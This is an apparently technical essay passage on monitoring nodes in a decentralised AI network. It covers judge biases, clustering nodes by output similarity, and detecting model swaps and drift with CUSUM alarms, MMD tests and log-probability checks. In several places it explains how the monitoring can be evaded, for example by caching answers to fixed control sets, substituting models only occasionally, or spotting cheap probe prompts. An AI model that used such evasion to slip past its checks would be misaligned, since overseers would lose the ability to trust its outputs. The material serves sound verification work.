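These results do not show how well the method ranks open-ended work. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, and the other benchmarks are mathematics, programming and exam problems with fixed answers or automatic tests. An organiser could have counted votes directly on most of them. For lease summaries, the quality of the ranking depends on the judges' taste, and AI judges have known biases.

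### Order and length

Many AI judges change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs. Reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 76% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Newer models are more consistent. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and the models were consistent on 78.5% to 89.4% of the pairs. But the bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent on 83% of those pairs, yet *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second answer when comparing summaries. Among 908 comparisons where the order affected its verdict,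 it chose the second answer in both orders in 794 and the first answer in both orders in one.

The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the advantage of either position, but it also makes a good judge look undiscerning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, add the order to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\gamma(s_1-s_2)+\beta]}}$$

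Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two answers' quality scores, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is its preference for the first answer. Let *D* be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. They prove that leaving out β shrinks the estimated sensitivity by a factor of about 1 − *D*<sup>2</sup> when the answers are close in quality, even if the organiser averages both orders. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so it appears about 36% as sensitive as it is.

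Without a term for answer order, an organiser who weights judges by sensitivity would penalise some of the wrong ones. In three of four datasets, adding this term changed which three judges looked worst. But one model that chose the first answer more than 99% of the time still had an estimated sensitivity of zero after the correction. Fortytwo's published formula has no order term, but an organiser can easily add one if they record which answer each judge saw first.

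Length matters less than order in these data. Adding only a length term reduced the model's prediction error by 1% or less, compared with 14–23% for the order term. A length limit on summaries would also address much of the length problem.

Scoring answers one at a time doesn't avoid position effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked judges to choose a score from a five-point list and changed the order of the options. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option too often and Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often, while GPT-OSS-120B, one of Fortytwo's members, chose close to evenly across positions. Averaging over different orders removed the bias but improved agreement with people only for strongly biased judges.

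### Preference for familiar answers

AI judges also tend to favour their own writing. Arena (2026), which runs the voting site, reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a strong model's answer is often better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality.

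Fortytwo's ban on judging one's own answer helps only partly, because many of its nodes run the same model and can still judge one another. In the lease network, D could vote for the answers of E and F. The preference can extend to a company's other models as well. Compared with human voters, and relative to how they treated other companies' models, Han and Kim's judges showed these differences:

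| Judge | Extra preference for its own company's models |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +13 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | −4 points (not clearly different from zero) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14 points |

A rule that only stops judges from rating their own company's models would miss some biases. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but favoured Anthropic's by 25 points more than people did. The human votes measure popularity, so a judge that differs from them isn't necessarily wrong.

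Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less likely to favor their own answers, but that the preference returned when the differences in style were removed more thoroughly. The judges may have been responding to content as well as style.

Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge doesn't help much. Han and Kim tested how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the human preference in 23 pairs of AI systems with a clear human favourite. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, failed on 16 pairs even with up to 100 verdicts. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human-labelled comparisons to identify judges that suit the task. In the lease network, a lawyer could rank some pairs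 of control summaries in advance, and each node would then have separate trust scores for answering and judging.

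## Clustering nodes by the similarity of their outputs

Grouping the answers to one question shows which nodes agree about one lease. Comparing the nodes themselves takes many prompts, because any two nodes can agree or disagree on a single prompt by chance. The organiser measures how much the answers from each pair of nodes differ across all the prompts, then looks for groups of similar nodes and for nodes that fit no group.

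### Measuring the distance between two nodes

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe a way to compare models using only their answers. With clustering added at the end, the procedure has six steps:

1. Send the same prompts to every node, several times each.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding.
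3. For each node and prompt, average the embeddings entry by entry.
4. Calculate the distance between every pair of nodes from these averages.
5. Cluster the nodes using the table of distances.
6. Flag any node that ends up alone or far from the rest.

For step 4, Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, define the distance between nodes *a* and *b* over *m* prompts as

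$$D_{ab}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \bar x_{aj}-\bar x_{bj}\rVert^2}$$

where *x̄<sub>aj</sub>* is node *a*'s average embedding for prompt *j*. If A and D are 0.2 apart on one prompt and 0.4 apart on another, their distance over both is the square root of (0.04 + 0.16)/2, or about 0.32.

Each question is repeated because a language model rarely gives the same answer twice. If a node's answers typically lie a distance *s* from their own average, the averages of two separate batches of *r* answers from that node will differ by about *s*√(2/*r*) by chance. With *s* = 0.25, this distance is 0.35 for single answers and 0.07 for batches of 25. Acharyya and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the models' estimated positions, and the main term of that bound halves when the number of repeats quadruples.

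The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, trained 100 variants of a small Qwen model, and the training data for half of them included questions about politics. Prompts about politics separated the two halves much better than the same number of prompts on unrelated subjects. But the chance of missing a difference falls quickly as prompts are added. If only one lease in five touches on the subject where two nodes differ, the chance that 14 random leases all miss it is less than 5%.

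### Choosing a clustering method

Suppose the procedure gives these distances for the seven nodes:

| Pair of nodes | Distance |
|---|---|
| Any two of D, E and F | 0.05 |
| Any two of A, B and C | 0.20 |
| One of A, B, C and one of D, E, F | 0.30 |
| G and any other node | 0.50 |

Clustering methods differ in what they assume about the number and size of the groups. The first three columns below follow *Clustering*, a guide to the scikit-learn software library. The last column applies each method to the seven nodes.

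| Method | What the organiser chooses | Groups it suits | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Number of groups | Similar sizes | With three groups: D–E–F, A–B–C and G |
| DBSCAN | Size of a neighbourhood | Uneven sizes, with outliers left out | At 0.25, leaves out G; at 0.10, leaves out A, B, C and G |
| HDBSCAN | Smallest allowed group | Uneven sizes and densities, with outliers left out | With a minimum of three: D–E–F and A–B–C, leaving out G |
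| Agglomerative | Number of groups, or a cut-off distance | Many groups, any measure of distance | A tree that can be cut at any height |

The DBSCAN results use a minimum of three nodes per neighbourhood, counting the node at its centre. K-means puts every node in a group and returns as many groups as the organiser requests, so it would divide seven identical nodes into three groups if asked. It also needs a position for each node instead of a table of distances. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues get positions from multidimensional scaling, which places the nodes as points so that the distances between them match those in the table.

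Agglomerative clustering seems the best choice for a small network. It starts with every node separate and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Here it joins D, E and F at 0.05, joins A, B and C at 0.20, merges those two groups at 0.30 and adds G at 0.50. If the organiser cuts the tree at 0.40, only G is an outlier. At 0.10, the only group is the three copies, D, E and F, and A, the most accurate node, becomes an outlier.

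Every method involves such choices. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no way of dividing points into groups can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions at once. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) explains that multiplying every distance by the same number must not change the groups, any grouping must be a possible result, and moving the members of each group closer together and the groups further apart must also leave the groups unchanged, which is called consistency. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) shows that methods that produce a tree can meet equivalent conditions together, which is a good reason to keep the whole tree and look at several cuts.

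Clustering methods can disagree widely about how many groups the same outputs form. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 AI-written metaphors on each of 12 topics and clustered them in three ways. One method found 22–41 groups per topic, HDBSCAN found 6–17 and a third found 4–23.

An organiser who only wants to find outliers can skip the clustering and compute each node's median distance to the other six. The median is 0.50 for G and 0.30 for every other node, including the copies.

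### The Gaia experiment

Gaia is a network of AI models that people run on their own computers. It divides its nodes into domains, and every node in a domain should run the same model with the same knowledge base, a store of documents the model can consult. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a node's answers can reveal that it breaks this rule.

They set up three nodes running Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. Each node answered 20 factual questions 25 times, which gave 1,500 answers in all. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. For each question, they measured the distance *D* between two nodes' average answers and each node's scatter σ, meaning how much its own answers varied. They counted two nodes as distinguishable if

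$$D>3\,(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$$

The scatter ranged from 0.0043 for Gemma 27B to 0.0062 for Llama. Yuan and colleagues reported that the average distances between models were 32 to 65 times the largest scatter, and concluded that an observer could easily tell which node had given an answer.

The ratios imply a largest scatter of 0.0048, but the text gives 0.0062, which would make them 25 to 51. More seriously, the distance and the scatter are on different scales. The distance adds up the squared differences over all 1,536 dimensions, while the scatter averages over them. Multiplying the scatter by the square root of 1,536, about 39, puts it on the same scale as the distance and raises Llama's scatter to 0.24.

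| Pair of models | Distance | Reported ratio | Ratio with a scatter of 0.0062 | Ratio on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B and Gemma 27B | 0.156 | 32.5 | 25.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 8B and Gemma 9B | 0.313 | 65.2 | 50.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 8B and Gemma 27B | 0.314 | 65.4 | 50.7 | 1.3 |

As a result, two honest nodes running identical software would usually fail the test. The averages of two batches of 25 independent answers from the same model differ by about 11σ by chance (√(2 × 1,536/25) ≈ 11.1), and the rule classifies nodes as different once the distance exceeds 6σ. Each node would have to give at least 86 answers per question to bring the chance distance below 6σ. The experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because no two of its nodes ran the same model with the same knowledge base.

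The averages differ between models by more than chance would produce. Chance would put the averages for Llama and Gemma 27B about 0.06 apart, and the measured distance is five times that. For the two Gemma models, it is about three times the chance distance. Single answers are much harder to attribute to a model, because two of Llama's answers to the same question are typically about 0.34 apart, compared with 0.43 for one answer from Llama and one from Gemma 27B. A classifier could do better if the answers varied little in the direction that separates the two models, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

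The second part of the experiment is weaker. Two nodes ran Gemma 9B, one using the Wikipedia page on Paris as its knowledge base and the other using the page on London. Their averages were 0.086 apart, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that knowledge bases can also be reliably distinguished. But the scatter was 0.0072, so two batches from a single node would differ by about 0.080. The knowledge base may have made little difference to the answers on most questions, although the largest distance, 0.188 on a question about bridges in Paris, is well above chance.

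These distances are also a poor measure of accuracy. The largest distance between models, 0.529, came from the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Llama and Gemma 27B presumably both answered correctly but phrased their answers differently.

A fairer test compares the distance between nodes with the distances within each node. Helm, Ohata and Priebe suggest the energy distance, whose square is

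$$2\,E\lVert X-Y\rVert-E\lVert X-X'\rVert-E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here *X* and *X′* are two answers from one node, *Y* and *Y′* are two from the other, and *E* means the average over many answers. The result is zero if both nodes' answers follow the same distribution, however much they vary. It also distinguishes nodes whose answers have the same average but vary by different amounts, which the distance between averages would miss.

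Even a good test raises false alarms. A popular Gaia domain can have more than 1,000 nodes. Suppose ten of 1,000 nodes cheat, and a test catches all ten but also flags 1% of honest nodes. About half of the flagged nodes would then be honest. Yuan and colleagues propose 12-hour rounds of checks, and give the example of rewarding nodes with a clean record over the past ten rounds. If false alarms were independent between rounds, about 10% of honest nodes would miss that reward. A flagged node might be suspended, and a malicious one could lose the money it had staked.

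Operators who cheat only occasionally would often escape detection. If the Llama node sent one request in ten to Gemma 27B, its average answer would move by only 0.03, less than half the distance expected by chance between two batches from Llama. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can detect substitution at this rate with a few hundred requests, by testing a service against one declared model instead of against its peers. Legitimate differences in how companies serve the same model could cause false alarms, so the paper also tests 26 honest services. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on all of them.

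### What an outlier can mean

In a Gaia domain, an outlier suggests that something is wrong, because every node should be running the same software. Operators in the lease network, however, choose their own models, so an organiser who wants varied opinions should expect some outliers.

The operator may have swapped the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists other changes that make a service depart from its declared model, including lower numerical precision, further training and hidden instructions in the prompt. The distance between outputs alone doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

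Hidden instructions can strongly affect a node's outputs. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues made 550 variants of one Llama 2 model, each with a different sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher placed before every prompt. Half the sentences praised his statistics and half concerned his support for eugenics. The variants were asked 100 questions about Fisher, once each, and their answers separated clearly into the two groups. In the lease network, an instruction to write for landlords could make a node an outlier in the same way.

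A technical fault is often easier to recognise. If a node's answers stop mid-sentence or come back in the wrong language, a person can spot the problem by reading a few of them. Gaia's design also flags slow responses, timeouts and server errors separately from unusual answers, which helps distinguish a broken node from a dishonest one.

A node may also have a different knowledge base. If G can consult this year's housing law and the other six rely on their training, G's output will differ from theirs on every lease that the new law affects, and G's will be correct. The difference may also be harmless, since a node that writes short, plain summaries can be far from nodes that write long, formal ones. Sometimes the outlier is the only node that detected the contradiction about the boiler.

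Some systems nevertheless trust a node less the further its output is from the others. *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) deals with networks where the nodes train a model together by exchanging its parameters. It clusters the parameters, scores each node's trust by its closeness to the centre of the cluster, and excludes nodes with low scores. When some nodes deliberately trained on corrupted data, this improved accuracy by an average of 24.8% on a standard set of images. Honest nodes training the same model can be expected to end up with similar parameters, but honest answers to an open-ended question can differ widely.

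Nesa's *Consensus-based Distribution Verification (CDV)*, a design for a decentralised network, is more cautious. It compares the statistical distribution of nodes' outputs, adjusts its thresholds using past data, and treats a discrepancy as a reason to investigate further. But any comparison with peers assumes that most of them are honest and that they fail independently. *VeriLLM* describes both assumptions as brittle.

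An outlier therefore calls for new control tasks, not an automatic cut in its trust score. The right action depends on a node's existing score as well as its position:

| Trust score | Close to other nodes | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| High, with a long record | Keep the weight and continue routine controls. | Keep the weight for now. Ask a lawyer to read some leases where the node disagrees, and send new controls in case it has changed. |
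| Uncertain, with a short record | Give it a newcomer's weight. Don't raise the score for agreeing with others. | Send extra controls before relying on it. |
| Low, with a long record | Reduce the weight, and check whether its neighbours make the same mistakes. | Stop counting its votes, look for a fault, and readmit it if it passes new controls. |

G belongs in the bottom right cell, since it was right on only half its controls. If A were the outlier, the organiser should be less suspicious, because A's disagreements may be the most valuable answers in the network. The organiser should also investigate more urgently, because A's large weight will do the most damage if A has got worse. Comparing A's answers with its earlier ones would help to show which is true.

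### When different models give similar answers

Clustering can separate nodes only if their answers differ, and answers from different companies' models can be very similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, 50 times. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

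In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. They warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this evidence weaker than it looked. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same question in the same general style. Some of the effect remains, because pairs in the original study exceeded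 0.8 two to three times as often.

An AI model also labeled what each metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. One idea dominated, with many rare ones around it. A clustering method designed to leave out isolated points could easily discard the rare ideas as noise.

Neither study compared the models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison using standard creativity tasks. They found that the models' answers were substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure.

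Outputs from different companies' models may be becoming more similar. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, measuring distance as one minus the cosine similarity. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different companies were about 0.50 apart in the earliest group of releases and less than 0.40 apart in the latest. On the requests from Jiang and colleagues' study, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

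It is still possible to tell nodes apart. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and found that, on average, about eight models had written them. That number would be one if each model's answers were completely distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if nothing in the answers indicated which model wrote them.

Averaging makes such traces easier to detect. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between two nodes' averages is

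$$\sqrt{w_1+w_2-2c}$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the average similarities between answers from the same node, and *c* is the average similarity between answers from different nodes. If each node's answers have a similarity of 0.85 to one another and 0.77 to the other node's, the averages are 0.40 apart. With 25 answers each, chance would account for only 0.11. This also means that Patel and colleagues' trend doesn't necessarily make nodes harder to distinguish. That depends on whether each model has also become more repetitive, which they couldn't measure because they collected one answer per prompt.

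For the lease network, a fixed similarity threshold such as 0.8 is a poor way to decide that two nodes behave alike, since two answers with different ideas can easily exceed it. The organiser should compare each distance between nodes with the variation among a node's own repeated answers to the same prompts. Prompts that nearly every model answers the same way also waste money. One example is a request for a metaphor about time, which was among the least varied of the 12 topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

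If six of seven nodes cluster around an answer that most models would give anyway, the cluster is weak evidence that this answer is good or that the seventh node's answer is bad.

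## Detecting change in a node over time

Suppose node B, which was right on 80% of its first 50 control tasks, gets only 12 of the next 20 right. Its operator may have installed a weaker model, the new tasks may have been harder, or every node in the pool may have got worse at once. It could also be bad luck, since a node that is still right 80% of the time gets 12 or fewer right in about 3% of batches of 20. With seven such nodes and a weekly batch for each, a score that low would occur about once a month.

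### Telling the causes apart

To separate these causes, the organiser needs every node to repeat a fixed set of control leases, with known answers, at regular intervals.

| Cause | B on the fixed set | Other nodes on the fixed set | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B changed | Falls | No change | Only B does worse |
| The tasks got harder | No change | No change | Most nodes do worse |
| The whole pool changed | Falls | Fall | Most nodes do worse |
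| Chance | Falls, then recovers | No change | No lasting pattern |

Comparing B only with its peers would miss the third cause. If all seven nodes became less accurate in the same way, their rate of agreement and the distances between their outputs could stay the same. This can easily happen when several operators rent the same commercial model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart, with the same questions and settings. At the low reasoning setting, its accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%.

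An AI model that marks the controls can itself change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current AI judge repeatedly re-scores these items. Because the items and the human scores stay the same, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. The method detected a swap from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

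Li also tested the practice, common among companies, of running an ordinary significance test on recent scores every time a new one arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the chances accumulate. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5%, however often the organiser checks.

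A dishonest operator could save its answers to the fixed set and return them each time, so the organiser should use that set only to detect change and keep basing the trust score on controls that each node sees once. It is suspicious if a node's results stay perfect on the fixed set but fall on fresh controls of similar difficulty.

### The cumulative-sum alarm

A smoothed trust score reacts quickly to a change, but it also moves a lot by chance. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a better basis for an alarm. Hospitals use it to monitor surgical results, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the version for outcomes that are either good or bad. To watch for a fall in B's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the organiser updates a running total *S* after each control task:

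$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t),\qquad W_t=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{0.4}{0.2}=+0.69 & \text{if B is wrong}\\[2ex]\ln\dfrac{0.6}{0.8}=-0.29 & \text{if B is right}\end{cases}$$

Each step is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the answer would be if B's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60%. A wrong answer is twice as probable after the fall, so it adds 0.69 to the total. A right answer is three-quarters as probable, so it subtracts 0.29. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of right answers can't offset the wrong answers from a later decline.

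Suppose B gets one control wrong, then three right, then two wrong. The total after each answer is 0.69, 0.41, 0.12, 0, 0.69 and 1.39. If the organiser sets the alarm at 4, six wrong answers in a row will trigger it, and so will a longer run in which B is wrong too often.

While B is still right 80% of the time, the total tends to fall by 0.09 per control, so it stays near zero. Once B's accuracy drops to 60%, the total rises by an average of 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.105, per control. Dividing the threshold of 4 by this average gives the standard estimate of about 38 controls to reach it. If 5% of tasks are controls, B will have handled about 760 tasks by then. The estimate is slightly high, and the true average is closer to 33 controls.

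A lower threshold detects the fall sooner but raises more false alarms. The last column is my own calculation for a node that stays at 80%.

| Threshold | Controls needed to detect the fall | Controls between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | about 290 |
| 4 | 38 | about 850 |
| 5 | 48 | about 2,400 |
| 6 | 57 | about 6,600 |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays detection by about ten more controls, but makes false alarms almost three times rarer. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of *e<sup>h</sup>* on the average time between false alarms for any threshold *h*. This bound is very cautious, since it guarantees only 55 controls for a threshold of 4. The organiser also has to allow for the size of the network, because with seven nodes like B and a threshold of 4, one of them will raise a false alarm about every 120 rounds of controls,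 or every 2,400 leases.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that Page's procedure is nearly optimal. When false alarms must be rare, no other detector with the same evidence and the same false-alarm rate has a much shorter worst-case delay. To detect a change sooner, the organiser needs more controls or more informative ones. Doubling the share of controls to 10% would cut the delay from 760 tasks to 380.

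The alarm also depends on knowing B's original accuracy, and 50 controls leave that uncertain. Suppose B was always right 70% of the time and had been lucky in those 50. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives an approximation for such alarms, which implies that this one would go off after roughly 90 controls even though nothing had changed. A longer initial record makes a false alarm less likely. The organiser can also detect improvement by running a second total with the accuracies reversed, since a node that suddenly gets better has probably changed its model too.

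### Comparing old and new answers

Control tasks measure accuracy, but they are expensive and slow. A two-sample test asks only whether a node's old and new answers come from the same distribution, so nobody has to mark them. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a function *k* that measures how similar two answers are:

$$\text{MMD}=E[k(\text{old},\text{old}')]+E[k(\text{new},\text{new}')]-2\,E[k(\text{old},\text{new})]$$

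*E* is again an average over many answers, so the result is about zero if nothing has changed. If *k* is cosine similarity, the result is the squared distance between average embeddings from the clustering procedure, but computed between one node's old and new answers instead of between two nodes' answers.

Chance alone produces small differences, so the organiser also needs a way to tell how large an MMD is surprising, and a permutation test is a simple one. The organiser mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. After doing this a thousand times, they can conclude that the node has changed if fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

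Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the MMD to check whether companies were serving the models they advertised. They measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. This simple measure worked better with small samples than the more thorough ones they tried. In simulations, they asked five open models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and then altered the models, either by storing the weights at lower precision or by adding a hidden watermark to the text. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across alterations was 77.4%, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

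The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest change tried. It caught every swap to a different model except those within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. It also detected further training on computer code from a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, so an organiser doesn't have to guess which subject a change will affect.

In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One of Perplexity's services differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Some differences may be harmless, though, since the MMD between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks.

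A sensitive test will flag changes that no customer of the lease network would care about. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that lets the user set a tolerance and responds only when a particular behaviour has shifted by more than that amount. The test needed hundreds of prompts when it was tried on toxicity and translation quality.

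### Silent changes in commercial services

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a single letter, "x", to 189 services over more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts far outside the normal range. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

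The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a network of seven rented models would have about six suspected changes a year. Almost all the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay fixed because anyone can download their weights. Of four companies the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services they checked on one marketplace reveal these probabilities.

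Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that last limitation. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But on a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

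The researchers found such prompts by trial and error, then sent each of five prompts three times a day. If both tokens are equally likely, the three answers to one prompt will all begin with the same token a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

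Changes like this can happen without deception. According to the same paper, bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

Resellers are a greater worry. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it, and found that 187 research papers had used them. In a closer examination of three services, 11 of the 24 models on offer failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time, while the resellers' versions were right about 37% of the time.

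Zhang and colleagues infer that a service has substituted a model only when the fingerprint matches another specific model, because worse answers can also come from an unstable connection or a different configuration. They also warn that passing the check once doesn't show that a service will stay the same. Repeating the check need not be expensive, since *KBF* (2026) reports an audit of GPT-6 Astra for about $0.67.

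The node and the official service should be tested on the same day. In the Gemini 3 Flash experiment, the official model changed enough that an auditor using a month-old reference could have accused an honest reseller. Like control tasks, these test prompts should look like ordinary requests, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns. A prompt that is just "x" is easy to recognise, so these very cheap checks are better at catching careless operators than determined cheats.

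### The route to the model matters

Two nodes can use the same model and still behave differently, because their requests may pass through different software and companies. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Grok 4 to rate a piece of pseudo-science out of 100. On the website, the average rating rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, although xAI had announced no new version. Through the API, it stayed at about 25. An organiser who tested only the API would have missed the change.

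Sometimes even a node's operator doesn't know that the node has changed. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examined gateways, the programs that pass requests to model providers. After an error, one gateway sent the request to a different provider and still reported an ordinary success.

*IB2* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) proposes a testing protocol that attaches each score to a complete system instead of a model name. The system description covers the model version, route, numerical precision, reasoning setting, request size limits, tools, required output format and testing program. Before a scored run, the protocol checks whether the route can handle the tasks.

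The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27 out of 100 on the same 128 office tasks when accessed by three different routes. The first route accepted only 4 images per request, while some tasks needed 13. The second stopped output after 32,768 tokens, although its advertised limit was eight times higher. Both limits were discovered only after the runs.

These numbers illustrate the problem well, but they are weak evidence of how much routes usually matter. Each route had a single run, so the six-point gap between the second and third could be noise. The tasks are private and were deliberately demanding, and all three researchers work for a company that sells AI systems to businesses. Still, the lease network could easily have the same problem. If B's provider began to cut off long documents, B would miss contradictions near the end of long leases, and the organiser would never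 detect this with a fixed set of short leases. The organiser should include some leases close to the longest it expects to handle, and ask operators to report any change of model, provider or settings. When an operator reports a change, the organiser can start a new trust record without waiting for an alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

When a node's alarm goes off, the first step is to lower its weight temporarily. For B, the organiser can treat its accuracy as 60%, which cuts its weight on two-answer questions from 1.39 to 0.41. This can change the result of a vote. When A and B voted "yes" on the boiler question and the other five nodes voted "no", "yes" won by 3.58 to 2.95. With B's reduced weight, "no" wins by 2.95 to 2.60.

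The next step is a retest with fresh controls, leaving out the results that triggered the alarm, because an unlucky run can trigger one even when nothing has changed. With 50 new controls and a pass mark of 36, a node that is still right 80% of the time passes 94% of the time, and one that has fallen to 60% passes only 5% of the time. A lawyer should also mark some of B's recent live work, in case its operator treats controls differently. The retest matters even more if a comparison of outputs raised the alarm, since it shows whether the change affected accuracy at all.

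If B fails, the organiser should quarantine it by still sending it tasks but not counting its votes. The organiser can then use B's answers to judge whether the operator has fixed the problem. B can return with a new trust score based mainly on results since the change, much like a newcomer. The organiser shouldn't take an operator's deposit after a single alarm, because false alarms are certain to happen eventually.

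If the whole pool gets worse on the fixed set, reducing every weight may not change most verdicts. The organiser should instead report lower confidence and send more leases to a lawyer until it finds the cause.

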